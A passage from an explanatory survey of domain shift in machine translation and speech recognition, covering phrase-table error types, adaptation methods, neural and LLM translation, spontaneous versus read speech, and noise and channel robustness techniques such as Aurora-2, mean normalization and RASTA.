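| Cross-entropy difference | Under 7% | 101 |

These figures leave out words that a model does not know, which could favour a small selection with a small vocabulary. When the researchers gave the models the same vocabulary, the best score rose only to 102. The experiment shows that a small, suitable part of a collection can be more useful than the whole, but defining what was suitable took 48 million words of Parliament text. Moore and Lewis intended the selected text for systems such as machine translation, but had not yet shown that it improved translations.

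## Machine translation outside its training text

A phrase-based translation system uses a phrase table, a list of short word sequences and their translations. The table is built from parallel text, which is scarce and often comes from parliaments. In *Measuring Machine Translation Errors in New Domains*, Irvine, Morgan and colleagues (2013) called it standard practice to train on parliamentary proceedings and translate "all sorts of new text". They trained a French-to-English system on 8 million sentences of the Canadian Hansards and tested it on news commentary, medical documents, scientific abstracts and film subtitles.

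### One line from a medical document

A human translated one medical test line, "mode et voie(s) d'administration", as "method and route(s) of administration". The system translated it as "fashion and voie(s) of directors".

The phrase table had no entry for "voie(s)", so the system copied the word unchanged. The table had translations for "mode", but "method" was not among them. It listed both "administration" and "directors" as translations of "administration", probably because politicians often mention a "conseil d'administration", a board of directors.

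The system then scores the possible combinations. Koehn and Schroeder (2007), in *Experiments in Domain Adaptation for Statistical Machine Translation*, give the score of an English candidate E for a French sentence F as

score(E, F) = exp(λ₁h₁ + λ₂h₂ + …)

Each h is a feature of the candidate, such as the logarithm of its phrase-table probability or of its language-model probability. Other features cover word order and length. Developers tune the weights λ on a small set of translated sentences. With only the first two features, each weighted 1, the score is the product of the two probabilities. The figures below are invented.

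| Candidate | Phrase table | Parliamentary language model | Score | Medical language model | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| of directors | 0.4 | 0.02 | 0.008 | 0.01 | 0.004 |
| of administration | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.001 | 0.06 | 0.006 |

A language model trained on medical text would correct this choice. It could not produce "method" or "route(s)", because the phrase table offers neither.

The search program cannot score every combination, so it builds translations piece by piece and keeps only the highest-scoring partial ones. It can discard the right translation if the opening words score badly.

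Irvine and colleagues sorted wrong word choices into four categories:

- **Seen:** the French word never occurred in the training text, like "voie(s)".
- **Sense:** the word occurred, but never with the translation needed here, like "mode".
- **Score:** the system knew the right translation but gave another one a higher score, as with "administration".
- **Search:** the right translation would have scored highest, but the program discarded it too early.

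### How often each error occurred

To count the errors, Irvine and colleagues linked each French word to its counterpart in the human translation and checked whether the system had produced the same English word for it. If not, they used the phrase table to classify the error as seen, sense or score. They counted the few search errors as score errors. The method treats a harmless synonym as an error, so even on Hansard test sentences only 67.6% of the links were counted as correct.

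| Test text | Correct (%) | Seen errors (%) | Sense errors (%) | Score errors (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News commentary | 57.4 | 5.7 | 11.0 | 25.8 |
| Medical documents | 56.0 | 9.3 | 16.2 | 18.6 |
| Scientific abstracts | 56.2 | 10.2 | 13.6 | 20.0 |
| Subtitles | 55.8 | 5.3 | 13.9 | 25.1 |

Score errors were the most common kind in all four domains, but also on the Hansards, so most of them may have little to do with domain shift. Adding parallel text from the target domain is a better test, because it should reduce the errors that domain shift causes. Mixing in a phrase table trained on such text reduced seen errors by 45–68% and sense errors by 3–30% in the three domains other than news. Score errors hardly changed in scientific abstracts and increased in medical documents and subtitles.

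The new text corrected many score errors but also created others. In medical documents, 5.3% of all links changed from score errors to correct translations, while 3.1% changed from correct to score errors. Another 2.6% changed from sense errors to score errors, because a correct translation added to the phrase table, such as "method", can still score lower than a wrong one, such as "fashion".

Many of the affected words were ordinary. In scientific abstracts, "mesures" usually meant "measurements", but the Hansard system tended to translate it as "savings", "actions", "issues" or "provisions". It translated "finis", meaning "finite", as "finish", "finished" or "more".

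### Repairing one part at a time

Counting errors does not show how much each kind lowers the quality of a translation. The researchers therefore changed one part of the Hansard system at a time, using material from the mixed phrase table:

1. For seen errors, they added only entries with a French word that the Hansards lacked.
2. For sense errors, they added only new translations of French phrases already in the table.
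3. For score errors, they kept only the entries that both tables shared, and replaced the Hansard scores with the mixed ones.

| Test text | Hansard system (BLEU) | Gain from new words | Gain from new senses | Gain from new scores | Mixed system (BLEU) | Trained on target domain only (BLEU) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical documents | 28.7 | 2.3 | 1.9 | 1.3 | 36.6 | 34.6 |
| Scientific abstracts | 26.1 | 1.6 | 1.2 | 2.6 | 32.2 | 30.7 |
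| Subtitles | 15.1 | 0.9 | 1.3 | 1.3 | 18.5 | 18.5 |

The last column gives the most direct evidence of domain shift. The medical system had about 4% as much French training text as the Hansard system, yet it scored almost six points higher on medical documents. On news commentary, none of the three repairs raised BLEU by more than about 1%. Irvine and colleagues concluded that news, the domain usually used to test adaptation, is unrepresentative.

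They attributed most of the loss elsewhere to unknown words and unknown senses. Their figures support this more clearly for medical documents than for scientific abstracts, where new scores gave the largest single gain. But the score test left out all the new entries, which would have competed with the old ones in a real system.

To measure search errors, the researchers varied how many partial translations the program kept. Raising the limit from 10 to 200 added about one BLEU point in every domain, and raising it to 1,000 added nothing more. They used 200 in all the other tests, so search errors account for little of the loss.

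These results probably understate the problem of running a parliamentary system on other text without adapting it. The Hansard system already had a language model trained on the target domain and weights tuned on a few thousand target sentence pairs. The researchers had also standardized British, American and Canadian spellings, which cut the effect of unseen words in news by more than half.

### When parliamentary text helps

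Developers with a little parallel text from the target domain often added a large parliamentary corpus to it. In *Analysing the Effect of Out-of-Domain Data on SMT Systems*, Haddow and Koehn (2012) tested whether the added data helps by supplying more phrase-table entries or by improving the scores of existing ones. They combined Europarl, the proceedings of the European Parliament, with news commentary in eight language pairs and with subtitles in eight. The table shows average changes in BLEU on the news or subtitle test set.

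| Starting text | Added text | New scores only | New entries only | Everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Europarl | News commentary | +0.8 | +1.3 | +1.7 |
| Europarl | Subtitles | +1.5 | +5.7 | +6.2 |
| News commentary | Europarl | +0.3 | +1.0 | +0.5 |
| Subtitles | Europarl | −0.2 | +0.6 | +0.2 |

New entries helped more than new scores in every case. When the starting text came from the target domain, Europarl was most useful as a source of missing entries, and using its scores as well lowered results by about half a point. Europarl improved the translation of words that occurred fewer than 30 times in the target training text but slightly worsened the translation of more common words. A small target corpus has enough examples of common words to show how they are translated in its domain, and a parliamentary corpus can outweigh those examples.

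### Three ways to adapt

Koehn and Schroeder compared several ways to use 37 million French words from Europarl and 1.2 million from news commentary, and tested each on news commentary.

| Method | BLEU |
|---|---|
| Europarl only | 25.1 |
| News commentary only | 25.9 |
| Both corpora pooled | 26.7 |
| Both pooled, but language model from news commentary only | 27.5 |
| Separate phrase tables with separate weights | 27.6 |

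"Experiments in Domain Adaptation for Statistical Machine Translation" (Koehn and Schroeder, 2007) compared ways of training a system to translate news commentary when most of the available training text came from European Parliament proceedings. A system trained only on the small news commentary corpus did better than one trained only on the parliamentary corpus, which was 30 times larger. Keeping a separate phrase table for each corpus gained about one BLEU point over pooling the text, and changing only the language model gained nearly as much.

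In *Mixture-Model Adaptation for SMT*, Foster and Kuhn (2007) divided a Chinese–English training collection into seven corpora, trained models on each, and averaged them, giving more weight to corpora that resembled the text to be translated. On newswire, adapting the language model raised BLEU from 30.3 to 31.2, and adapting the phrase table raised it to 30.9. Adapting both did no better than adapting the language model alone. They could also set the weights from the Chinese text to be translated, without translated examples from its domain. Adapting the language model this way raised BLEU on a mixed-genre test set from 27.6 to 28.6. Later versions of these mixtures gained 1.7 to 2.0 points in tests by Chen, Kuhn and Foster (2014).

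Axelrod, He and Gao (2011), in *Domain Adaptation via Pseudo In-Domain Data Selection*, discarded most of the general training text. They applied Moore and Lewis's cross-entropy difference to both the Chinese and English sides of 12 million sentence pairs to find those most like travel conversations. A system trained on the 35,000 closest pairs scored 42.3, compared with 40.5 for one trained on all 12 million.

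That gain was measured on only 504 test sentences. On the development set, which the researchers had also used for tuning, the 35,000 pairs scored three points below the full collection, and 150,000 pairs only matched it. Selection clearly produced much smaller systems of similar quality, but the evidence that it improved translation is weaker. The best result on both sets came from combining a phrase table trained on 150,000 selected pairs with one trained on 30,000 real travel sentences. The selected sentences were still unlike real travel sentences. The best language model trained on them had a perplexity of 77 on travel conversations, compared with 37 for a model trained on travel text.

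### Early neural translation

Neural translation systems, which began to replace phrase-based ones around 2016, were initially worse at translating text from outside their training domain. In *Six Challenges for Neural Machine Translation*, Koehn and Knowles (2017) trained a German-to-English system of each kind on each of five corpora: law, medical documents, software texts, the Koran and subtitles. On their own domains the two kinds were about equal, with average BLEU scores of 30.9 for the neural systems and 31.7 for the phrase-based ones. On the other four domains the averages were 3.9 and 6.8, and the neural system scored lower in 17 of the 20 combinations of training and test domain.

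The kind of error also changed. Each system below translated the subtitle "Schaue um dich herum", which means "Look around you".

| Training text | Phrase-based output | Neural output |
|---|---|---|
| Law | In order to implement dich Schaue. | Sughum gravecorn. |
| Medical | Schaue by dich around. | EMEA / MB / 049 / 01-EN-Final Work progamme for 2002 |
| Software | To Schaue by itself. | Switches to paused. |
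| Koran | And you see. | Take heed of your own souls. |
| Subtitles | Look around you. | Look around you. |

Readers can tell from untranslated German words that something went wrong, but not from a fluent mistranslation such as "Take heed of your own souls". Müller, Rios and Sennrich (2019), in *Domain Robustness in Neural Machine Translation*, found the same difference more generally. In unfamiliar domains, phrase-based output mostly kept the meaning but read badly, while neural output mostly read well but did not keep the meaning. Phrase-based errors can also be hard to notice, as in "Of directors" and "And you see", because only seen errors (those caused by words absent from the training text) leave a foreign word in the output.

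### What BLEU cannot compare

In Koehn and Knowles's tests, the phrase-based system trained on law scored 18.2 on medical documents, compared with 43.5 for a system trained on medical documents. The phrase-based system trained on the Koran had a similar score of 18.8 on the Koran, but this was the best score any system achieved on that text.

BLEU measures how closely a translation matches human translations, so it tends to be higher for text with set phrases than for text that can be translated in many ways, and it rises when the test set has several human translations of each sentence. Domain shift is therefore better measured by comparing the Hansard system's 28.7 on medical documents with the medical system's 34.6 than with its own 37.4 on the Hansards. BLEU also does not weight errors by seriousness, so a dangerous mistranslation in a drug leaflet may lower the score no more than a harmless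 synonym.

Newer metrics, which learn from human ratings of translations, also perform poorly in domains they were not trained on, according to *Fine-Tuned Machine Translation Metrics Struggle in Unseen Domains* (2024).

### Large language models

Large language models are trained on huge, varied collections of text before being adapted to translation. *Salute the Classic* (2024) repeated the five-domain test with Llama 2 (2023) and found that it did better than earlier neural systems both inside and outside its training domain. But a version fine-tuned on the Koran still scored up to 40 BLEU points lower on law than one fine-tuned on law, and a version fine-tuned on medical text translated "Tatort" (crime scene) as "the scene of the accident". A larger Llama 2 fine-tuned on all five domains together mostly overcame the problem in those domains. It came within 0.3 points of the specialized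 version on the Koran and beat the specialized versions on the other four.

By 2025 general-purpose models were among the best translation systems. *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) reports on a contest in which people judged 60 systems on several kinds of text. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro did best overall. Speech was the hardest domain, probably because of errors in the automatic transcripts, and literary text was the easiest. However, the organizers had deliberately picked difficult documents for speech, news and social media but not for literature. They also chose domains that people could judge without specialist knowledge, so the main ranking is weak evidence of how well the systems translate medical or legal text. Separate tests showed that the best systems still had trouble with specialized terms and non-standard writing.

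In *Multi-Method Validation of Large Language Model Medical Translation*, Anyaegbuna (2026) tested four leading models from late 2025 on 22 medical documents in eight languages. All four scored above 0.92 on an automatic measure of similarity in meaning, with no significant difference between widely used languages and those with little training text. One wrong dose in a long document might barely change such a score, but the translations were still much better than the Hansard system's "fashion and voie(s) of directors".

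## Read speech against conversation

Around 1994, a recognizer that was state of the art on read *Wall Street Journal* sentences had a word error rate of about 67% on Switchboard's telephone conversations on set topics. Later systems, helped by more training data and better modelling, reduced this to 43%, as Lippmann (1997) recounts in *Speech recognition by machines and humans*. Human transcribers had an error rate of about 4% on Switchboard. On read sentences recorded in a quiet room, the best recognizers had a word error rate below 10%.

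Conversation may be harder for any recognizer, so a gap like this is not necessarily due to domain shift. In *Pronunciation Modeling by Sharing Gaussian Densities Across Phonetic Models*, Saraclar, Nock and Khudanpur (1999) trained a hidden Markov recognizer on 60 hours of Switchboard. It still had a WER of 39.4% on Switchboard test conversations, so matching the training data to the task was far from enough to make recognition accurate. To find out what made conversation difficult, researchers recorded the same people speaking in different ways.

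### Spontaneous requests to a computer

At a 1992 workshop held by the US defence research agency DARPA, Butzberger, Murveit and colleagues presented *Spontaneous Speech Effects In Large Vocabulary Speech Recognition Applications*. They used recordings of people asking a computer about air travel and later reading their own requests aloud. The recognizer had been trained almost entirely on read speech, including a corpus whose compilers had removed every sentence with a hesitation or self-correction. The researchers switched off the language model so that only the sound could affect the result, which is why even the read requests had a high error rate.

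| Test sentences | Number | WER (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Read versions | 241 | 33 |
| All spontaneous requests | 241 | 43 |
| Fluent spontaneous requests | 144 | 32 |
| Disfluent spontaneous requests | 97 | 56 |

Fluent spontaneous speech was as easy to recognize as read speech, so the disfluent sentences account for the whole difference. The comparison is not exact, because the 33% includes read versions of sentences that were originally disfluent. The "disfluent" category was also broad, covering drawn-out or heavily stressed words and long pauses as well as "um" and broken-off words.

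A filled pause such as "um" caused an error 92% of the time. The recognizer had to output some other word because its lexicon had no entry for "um", "uh" or a breath. A hand-written lexicon could have had the same gap. Long pauses caused errors 94% of the time, usually because the recognizer inserted words into the silence.

Butzberger and colleagues then changed the training speech and kept the test requests and the language model the same.

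| Training speech | Utterances | WER on spontaneous requests (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Read travel requests | 8,732 | 15.2 |
| Read travel requests and two other read corpora | 16,922 | 14.6 |
| Spontaneous travel requests | 7,545 | 10.2 |
| Read and spontaneous travel requests | 15,477 | 9.6 |

Training on spontaneous speech gave a third fewer errors than training on a slightly larger amount of read speech on the same subject, which is direct evidence of domain shift. Doubling the amount of read speech hardly helped. The researchers checked whether the read speech covered fewer combinations of sounds, and found that the largest read set covered them about as well as the spontaneous set. Recording conditions may explain part of the difference, because much of the read speech came from the researchers' own laboratory at SRI International, while the test requests came from several sites.

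Some of the extra errors involved words that sound alike only when people read carefully. The recognizer trained on read speech confused "for" with "four" and "to" with "two". People tend to pronounce "for" as "fer" and "to" as "tuh" in spontaneous speech, and the recognizer trained on spontaneous speech almost never made these mistakes.

### Conversations read aloud

In 1995 Mitch Weintraub and others at SRI ran a similar experiment on conversation, which Ostendorf, Byrne and colleagues describe in *Modeling Systematic Variations in Pronunciation via a Language-Dependent Hidden Speaking Mode*. The speakers held a conversation, then read a transcript of it aloud and also acted it out as if it were spontaneous. All three versions went over a telephone channel.

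| Version | WER (%) |
|---|---|
| Original conversation | 52.6 |
| Acted from the transcript | 37.4 |
| Read from the transcript | 28.8 |

The language model scores only the words, so it gives any word sequence the same probability whether the speaker is reading or conversing. A language model poorly matched to conversation would therefore handicap all three versions equally, and the 24-point gap must come from differences in the sound. The language model can still affect the size of the gap, because its probabilities determine more of the words when the sound is unclear.

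When people read the transcripts aloud, the WER was still 28.8%, about three times what good recognizers achieved on read newspaper sentences. The telephone channel and the unusual word sequences of conversation probably both contributed, so the language model may be responsible for some of the remaining errors.

Neither Ostendorf and colleagues nor Lippmann, who also describes the experiment, says what kind of speech the recognizer was trained on. If it was read speech, training on conversation might have closed part of the gap. If it was conversation, the recognizer did much better on read speech despite not being trained on it, which would mean that conversation is harder in itself. The experiment shows that speaking style causes errors, but not how many of them are due to domain shift.

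The result also seems to conflict with the 1992 study, in which fluent spontaneous speech was no harder than read speech. The results probably differ because people pronounce words more clearly for a computer than for another person. Some of the travellers even over-articulated to overcome the system's earlier mistakes.

### What speakers do to words

In conversation, people shorten and blur words they would pronounce fully when reading aloud. "Because" can lose its first syllable, and a small word such as "of" may last only a few milliseconds. Ostendorf and colleagues point out that these reductions are partly systematic. For example, "going to" can become "gonna" before a verb ("I'm gonna leave") but not before a noun ("I'm gonna Boston"). Speakers also tend to pronounce a word clearly when it introduces a new topic and to mumble it once it is familiar.

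Ellis (2005), in *Transforming Spontaneous to Read Speech*, aligned SRI recordings of the same sentences spoken spontaneously and read aloud. The resonances of the voice, which distinguish one vowel from another, covered a narrower range in the spontaneous versions, so the vowels were closer together. Differences between speakers were much larger than this difference between styles.

Linguists had also transcribed part of Switchboard sound by sound. Saraclar and colleagues compared 1,800 of these sentences with the pronunciations in a standard dictionary and found that 28% of the sounds differed. Because training relied on such a dictionary, it often paired a recording with sounds the speaker had not made.

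Recognizers also made more errors on fast speech, but adjusting for speed helped little. In *Effective Acoustic Modeling for Rate-of-Speech Variation in Large Vocabulary Conversational Speech Recognition*, using separate acoustic models for different speaking rates reduced errors on Switchboard by 2%. ISIP, a university speech research group, also lists false starts, interruptions, pauses within phrases, and the telephone's limited frequency range as difficulties.

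### Adding pronunciations to the dictionary

The obvious remedy was to add the reduced forms to the recognizer's dictionary, but each new form can make a word sound like another word. Finke and Waibel, in *Speaking Mode Dependent Pronunciation Modeling in Large Vocabulary Conversational Speech Recognition*, give the example of "kind of", which people often pronounce "kinda". If the dictionary allows "of" to be a single weak vowel, then "of" can sound exactly like "a" in every sentence, and only the language model can distinguish them. Finke and Waibel therefore entered 205 common sequences, such as "kind of" and "going to", as single words, so that "of" could be reduced inside "kind of" without being reduced everywhere else.

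For other words, they wrote about 20 rules that turn a full pronunciation into a reduced one, and estimated from Switchboard how often speakers apply each rule. The probability of a pronunciation is

P(pronunciation | word) = product of P(r) for the rules used × product of (1 − P(r)) for the rules not used ÷ Z

where Z makes the probabilities for each word add up to 1. Two of the rules apply to "having": one drops an "h" at the start of a word, and the other turns a final "ng" into "n". Suppose that their probabilities are 0.2 and 0.4. The full form then has a probability of 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48, "havin" has 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.32, "aving" has 0.12 and "avin" has 0.08. The recognizer can still accept "avin", but only if the sound supports it strongly.

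Finke and Waibel also let the probability of each rule vary with the word and its neighbouring sounds, and then with signs of speaking style, such as speed and word length.

| Weighting of the pronunciations | WER on Switchboard (%) | WER on CallHome (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 28.7 | 38.6 |
| By word and neighbouring sounds | 27.1 | 36.7 |
| By speaking style as well | 26.7 | 36.1 |

CallHome is a collection of more informal telephone calls. The weights reduced WER by 2.0 points on Switchboard and 2.5 on CallHome, but speaking style contributed only about half a point. In an earlier version of the system, adding the extra pronunciations without weights raised WER on Switchboard from 30.7% to 31.1%.

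The gains did not transfer easily to other recognizers. At a 1996 workshop, Ostendorf and colleagues tested a different recognizer with pronunciations developed for the Carnegie Mellon system that Finke and Waibel used. Adding them raised the recognizer's WER from 47.0% to 47.5%, or to 47.1% when the pronunciations were weighted by frequency. Ostendorf and colleagues suspected that the pronunciations were tuned to the Carnegie Mellon system's acoustic model.

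Saraclar and colleagues found that a recognizer could get better at identifying sounds while getting worse at identifying words. They used the linguists' transcripts to train acoustic models on what speakers had actually pronounced. On 451 test utterances, the error rate for individual sounds fell from 47.7% to 43.2%, but WER rose from 48.7% to 50.1%. So many words now had overlapping pronunciations that even a more accurate string of sounds could match several words.

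They changed the hidden Markov model instead of the dictionary. If speakers sometimes replace one sound with another, the states for the first sound can also produce vectors typical of the second. A word can then keep a single dictionary entry even when its pronunciation varies. This reduced WER from 39.4% to 37.7%. The new model had nearly twice as many parameters, but enlarging the ordinary model to a similar size did not help.

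These gains of about two points are much smaller than the 24-point gap between Weintraub's read and spontaneous recordings. One likely reason is that recognizers trained on Switchboard had already learned many reduced sounds under their full dictionary labels, so new dictionary entries added little information.

### Switchboard and CallHome from 1995 to 2015

According to ISIP, the best system in the April 1995 evaluation had a word error rate of 43% on Switchboard with speaker adaptation and 50% without it. In autumn 1997, six groups ran their recognizers on CallHome and on a newer collection, Switchboard-II. The lowest error rates were 35.1% on Switchboard-II and 53.7% on CallHome, and every system's error rate was 15 to 19 points higher on CallHome.

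That difference is weak evidence of domain shift from the training data, because people also find CallHome calls harder than Switchboard calls. *Achieving Human Parity in Conversational Speech Recognition* (2016) reports that professional transcribers made almost twice as many errors on CallHome. The best recognizer's error rate in 1997 was only about one and a half times as high on CallHome as on Switchboard. Lippmann's human error rate of 4% is close to the 4.1–4.5% that earlier work, cited in the 2016 paper, found for extremely careful transcription of similar calls. Quick transcription had an error rate of 9.6%.

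Speech recognizers improved quickly after 1997. *The IBM 2015 English Conversational Telephone Speech Recognition System* (2015) cites a Cambridge University error rate of 19.3% in the 2000 evaluation, which the Cambridge group attributed to "careful engineering". The best rate was still about 14% shortly before deep neural networks lowered it, and IBM's 2015 system, which used them, reached 8.0%. The evaluations used different conversations, so the figures show the trend rather than exact gains. They also show that hidden Markov recognizers could improve a great deal on conversation, given enough training data of that kind and years of work on one benchmark.

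### Recent recognizers

By 2021 the best published word error rate (WER) on Switchboard was 4.3%. *On the limit of English conversational speech recognition* (Tüske, Saon and Kingsbury, 2021) described its system as "practically reaching the limit of the benchmark". *Toward Zero Oracle Word Error Rate on the Switchboard Benchmark* (Faria, Janin and colleagues, 2022) rescored that system's output after correcting mistakes in the reference transcripts and relaxing some scoring rules, for example by ignoring "uh-huh". The system's WER fell to 2.3%, against 4.3% and 4.8% for two commercial services that used human transcribers.

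Most of the speakers in the Switchboard test also appear in the training data, and the developers had tuned their system on the test set, as they acknowledged. The score is therefore weak evidence of how well the system would transcribe a new caller. When Tüske and colleagues trained a recognizer on only 300 hours of Switchboard, its word error rate was 5.0% on Switchboard and 10.0% on CallHome.

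Live recognition is harder because the system has to produce words while the person is still talking. *Beyond Fresh Starts* (Chattopadhyay, Erdmann and Ostendorf, 2026) tested two recognizers of the kind used in voice assistants, both trained on Switchboard but not on CallHome. WER was 10.2–12.4% on Switchboard and 13.5–15.4% on CallHome, depending on the model and how it handled pauses. These recognizers keep only the last few seconds of sound, so a long silence or a few "uh-huh"s can push out useful context. Voice assistants usually avoid this by restarting the recognizer at each turn, but when restarted this way, the smaller model got about half of all first words wrong.

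The gap between read and spontaneous speech has narrowed but not closed. *A linguistic evaluation of transcription errors* (2026) reports that the best current system has a WER of about 2% on read speech and 5–12% on spontaneous speech. Many languages still have little transcribed conversation for training. *Monsoon* (2026) collected spontaneous speech in 50 languages and used it to train Whisper medium, a neural recognizer. It compared the result with IndicWhisper, which has the same architecture but different training data. The two models did equally well on IndicWhisper's test sets, but on spontaneous speech from independent collections, the model trained on Monsoon had an error rate 20 to 44 points lower, measured by a variant of WER.

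## Noise, telephones and microphones

Noise, telephone lines and microphones alter speech after it leaves the speaker's mouth, so researchers can vary them while keeping the speaker and the sentence the same. This is much harder with speaking style. Acero wrote in *Acoustical and Environmental Robustness in Automatic Speech Recognition* that even recognizers designed to work for any speaker often performed very poorly with a different type of microphone from the one used in training.

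### What noise and channels do to the features

Most recognizers of the period described sound with cepstral features. Droppo and Acero, in *Environmental Robustness*, explain how a typical recognizer computes them:

1. It cuts the recording into overlapping frames of about 25 milliseconds.
2. It measures the energy of each frame in 23 frequency bands, which are narrow at low frequencies and wide at high ones.
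3. It takes the logarithm of each energy.
4. It applies a discrete cosine transform, which turns the 23 logarithms into a set of weighted sums, and keeps the first 13.

For each frame, the hidden Markov model receives these 13 numbers, their rates of change, and the rates at which those rates change, for a total of 39 numbers.

A channel, such as a microphone or a telephone line, multiplies the energy in each band by a roughly fixed factor. Noise adds energy of its own. Let x be the log energy of the clean speech in one band, h the logarithm of the channel's factor and n the log energy of the noise. The total energy is exp(x + h) + exp(n), so the recognizer receives

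y = x + h + log(1 + exp(n − x − h))

Without noise, the last term is zero and the channel simply adds h to every frame. The cosine transform only forms weighted sums, so the channel adds a constant to the cepstral features too. The effect of noise depends on how loud the speech is, as in this invented example with natural logarithms:

| | Loud band | Quiet band |
|---|---|---|
| Clean speech, x | 10 | 4 |
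| Channel, h | −1 | −1 |
| Speech after the channel, x + h | 9 | 3 |
| Noise, n | 5 | 5 |
| Received, y | 9.02 | 5.13 |

The noise raises the loud band by only 0.02 but the quiet band by 2.13, so the difference between them shrinks from 6 to 3.9. It also hides changes in the quiet band. If the clean speech there rises from 4 to 5, the received value rises by only 0.19.

The equation leaves out how sound waves can reinforce or cancel each other. This effect averages out over many frames, but it can matter in a single frame where speech and noise are about equally strong.

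### Listeners and recognizers on the same recordings

Engineers measure noise by the signal-to-noise ratio in decibels (dB), which is 10 × log₁₀(speech energy ÷ noise energy). Speech at 30 dB sounds free of noise, and at 0 dB the noise is as strong as the speech. Lippmann collected several tests that compared recognizers with human listeners.

| Test | Recognizer without adaptation (% errors) | Best recognizer with adaptation (% errors) | Listeners (% errors) |
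|---|---|---|---|
| WSJ sentences, car noise at 10 dB | Over 40 | 12.8 | About 1 |
| Spoken digits, noise at 0 dB | Almost 100 | 40 | Under 1 |
| Business news, close-talking microphone | – | 6.6 | 0.4 |
| Business news, cheap desk microphone | – | About 24 | 0.8 |

For the first test, the organizers of a 1994 evaluation recorded people reading in a quiet place and added noise from a car travelling at about 60 miles per hour. Without adaptation, the error rate was also above 40% at the milder noise level of 16 dB. The organizers supplied recordings of the noise alone, which gave the adapted recognizer an advantage that a user's recognizer might lack. In the digit test, the recognizers had an error rate of only about 2% in quiet.

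The microphone test used four microphones in a slightly reverberant office with some background noise. Even with extensive adaptation, the best recognizer's error rate was nearly four times as high with the cheapest microphone as with the close-talking one.

Deshmukh, Duncan and colleagues describe the listening tests for the car-noise sentences and the microphones in *Benchmarking Human Performance for Continuous Speech Recognition*. Listeners could replay each recording as often as they liked, and the researchers corrected misspelled names. On the car-noise sentences, the listeners' error rate was 1.0% without noise and 1.1% at 10 dB. The figures of 0.4% and 0.8% for the microphones are based on majority votes among three people. Individual listeners had error rates of 1.5% with the close-talking microphone and 2.2% with the cheapest one, still far lower than the recognizer's.

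People could still understand nearly every word, so the noise had not made the words inaudible. But the comparison doesn't show whether the recognizers failed because they had trained on clean speech or because their methods were worse than human hearing at every task.

### Aurora-2

Researchers can use the Aurora-2 test to separate these explanations, because it varies the training recordings but keeps the test recordings the same. Hirsch and Pearce presented it in 2000 as part of a European effort to standardize speech recognition over telephone networks. The test recordings are spoken strings of digits, reduced to telephone quality, with noise added at signal-to-noise ratios from 20 dB down to −5 dB. Researchers train one recognizer on clean speech and another on speech with a mixture of noises. The second method is called multi-condition or multistyle training.

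Droppo and Acero give results for a later, stronger version of the standard recognizer, shown here as word error rates.

| Noise level in the test | Trained on clean speech (%) | Trained on noisy speech (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No noise | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| 20 dB | 5.4 | 1.2 |
| 10 dB | 34.0 | 4.0 |
| 0 dB | 84.6 | 33.6 |
| −5 dB | 92.9 | 70.5 |

At 10 dB, training on noisy speech removed almost nine-tenths of the errors, so nearly all of them must have come from the mismatch between training and test rather than from the difficulty of recognizing digits in noise. At −5 dB, most of the errors remained, so the noise itself was the main problem.

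Of the three sets of test recordings, set A has the same kinds of noise as the noisy training data (subway, babble, car and exhibition hall), and set B has four other kinds (restaurant, street, airport and railway station). The recognizer trained on noisy speech had an average error rate of 8.6% on set A and 10.2% on set B, so most of the benefit of training on noisy speech carried over to new kinds of noise. Unfamiliar noise may not explain the whole gap, since set B was also harder for the recognizer trained on clean speech.

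Set C has a different channel as well as noise. It was the easiest set for the recognizer trained on clean speech, at 31.7%, but the hardest for the one trained on noisy speech, at 12.0%. Training on many noises had evidently not prepared that recognizer for a new channel.

### Telephone lines

In *A study of speech recognition system robustness to microphone variations*, Chang and Zue (1994) tested how well a system could identify individual speech sounds in versions of the TIMIT corpus recorded through a close-talking microphone, a more distant microphone and telephone lines. Performance fell most when the system was trained on one kind of recording and tested on another. Downsampling, which discards high frequencies, significantly improved results for speech with a limited frequency range, though with some loss of accuracy.

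The distortion equation suggests why discarding information can help. A telephone line transmits very little above about 3.4 kHz, so h is strongly negative there and x + h falls below n. The recognizer receives only line noise in those bands, which it compares with what it learned about speech.

Lippmann and Carlson (1997), in *Speech recognition by humans and machines under conditions with severe channel variability*, note that people readily understand speech with everything above 3 kHz removed, or everything below 1 kHz. Recognizers trained on the full range became far less accurate in both cases. Lippmann and Carlson estimated the signal-to-noise ratio in each band and changed the probability calculation to allow for bands where the speech was missing. This raised accuracy on digits from below 50% to above 95% in many conditions.

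### Removing the channel

Cepstral mean normalization subtracts the average of each feature over the whole utterance. If the channel adds h to every frame, it also adds h to the average, so the subtraction cancels it:

(x + h) − (average of x + h) = x − average of x

Mean normalization doesn't require developers to know anything about the channel in advance, but the channel must stay the same throughout the utterance. Mokbel, Paches-Leal and colleagues (1994), in *Compensation of telephone line effects for robust speech recognition*, found from measurements that this is nearly true of a telephone call, because the line acts as a filter that changes only slowly. According to Droppo and Acero, mean normalization can reduce errors on telephone recordings by as much as 30%. On set C of Aurora-2, it cut the noise-trained recognizer's error rate from 12.0% to 6.4%, which supports the view that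 the new channel had caused many of the errors.

Mean subtraction fails in echoing rooms, because an echo that lasts longer than a frame mixes one speech sound into the next and no longer adds a constant. It also needs about four seconds of speech. If someone says only a long "s", the average is almost identical to the sound, so subtracting it removes the sound too. A long silence also shifts the average.

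RASTA (relative spectral) filtering works without waiting for the end of the utterance. It follows each feature over time and removes changes that are slower or faster than those of speech. Apart from a shift in time, the filtered value at frame t is

r(t) = 0.98 × r(t − 1) + 0.1 × [2x(t) + x(t − 1) − x(t − 3) − 2x(t − 4)]

The weights in the brackets add up to zero, so the filter soon removes a constant h. It also smooths out jumps too abrupt for the human mouth to produce. It can't remove noise that changes at the same speed as speech, such as another person's voice. Droppo and Acero report that it performs much like a running version of mean normalization, with slightly more errors.

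### Subtracting or modelling the noise

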